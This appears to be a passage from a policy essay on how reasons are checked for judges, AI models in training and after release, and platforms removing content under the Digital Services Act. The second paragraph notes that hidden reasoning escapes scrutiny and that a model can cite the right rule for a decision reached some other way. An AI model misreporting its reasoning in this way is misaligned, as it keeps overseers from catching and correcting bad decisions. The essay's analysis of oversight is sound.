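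A low score in training is in one way a harsher sanction than a reversal, because training makes the model less likely to repeat what it did, while a judge can ignore a reversal and write the same opinion next year. But the grader can penalize only the faults it detects. A losing party looks hard for mistakes in a judge's reasons, and few graders are as motivated. A developer could imitate this by having another model argue for the losing side and scoring the first model on whether its reason holds up against those arguments.

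After a model is released, sanctions on it mostly depend on people reading what it writes. Developers have some grounds for hiding its reasoning, though. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, warn that visible safety reasoning can leak harmful information and show attackers how the model decides. Hiding the reasoning protects the model from attackers, but it also means that most people who might object to a bad reason never see it. A short citation in the final answer is a poor substitute, because a model can cite the right rule for a decision it reached some other way.

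Platforms face a serious penalty in principle. The Commission announced that it had fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, in a notice cited by *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). But the studies of the database don't link any fine to vague statements of reasons, and a regulator can't examine 15 million statements a day. For a single removal, the main risk to the platform is that the user will challenge it.

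The strength of that threat depends on the information the user gets. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) define a decision as contestable if the affected person has enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. They point out that the person has to find the error. If a platform tells a photographer only that a picture broke its terms, she can't tell whether its software mistook a statue for a nude or a watermark for an advertisement, so she can complain but has nothing specific to dispute.

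A vague reason therefore makes a successful challenge less likely. It also doesn't bind the platform in later cases, because citing "other violation" for one photograph is consistent with either removing the next one or leaving it up. Kentucky's bail judges could cite "flight risk" in a similar way, and much of the early change in their decisions faded. The Commission could discourage vague reasons by drawing a random sample of removals, requiring the platform to produce each post and the exact clause it broke, and checking whether similar posts had stayed up.
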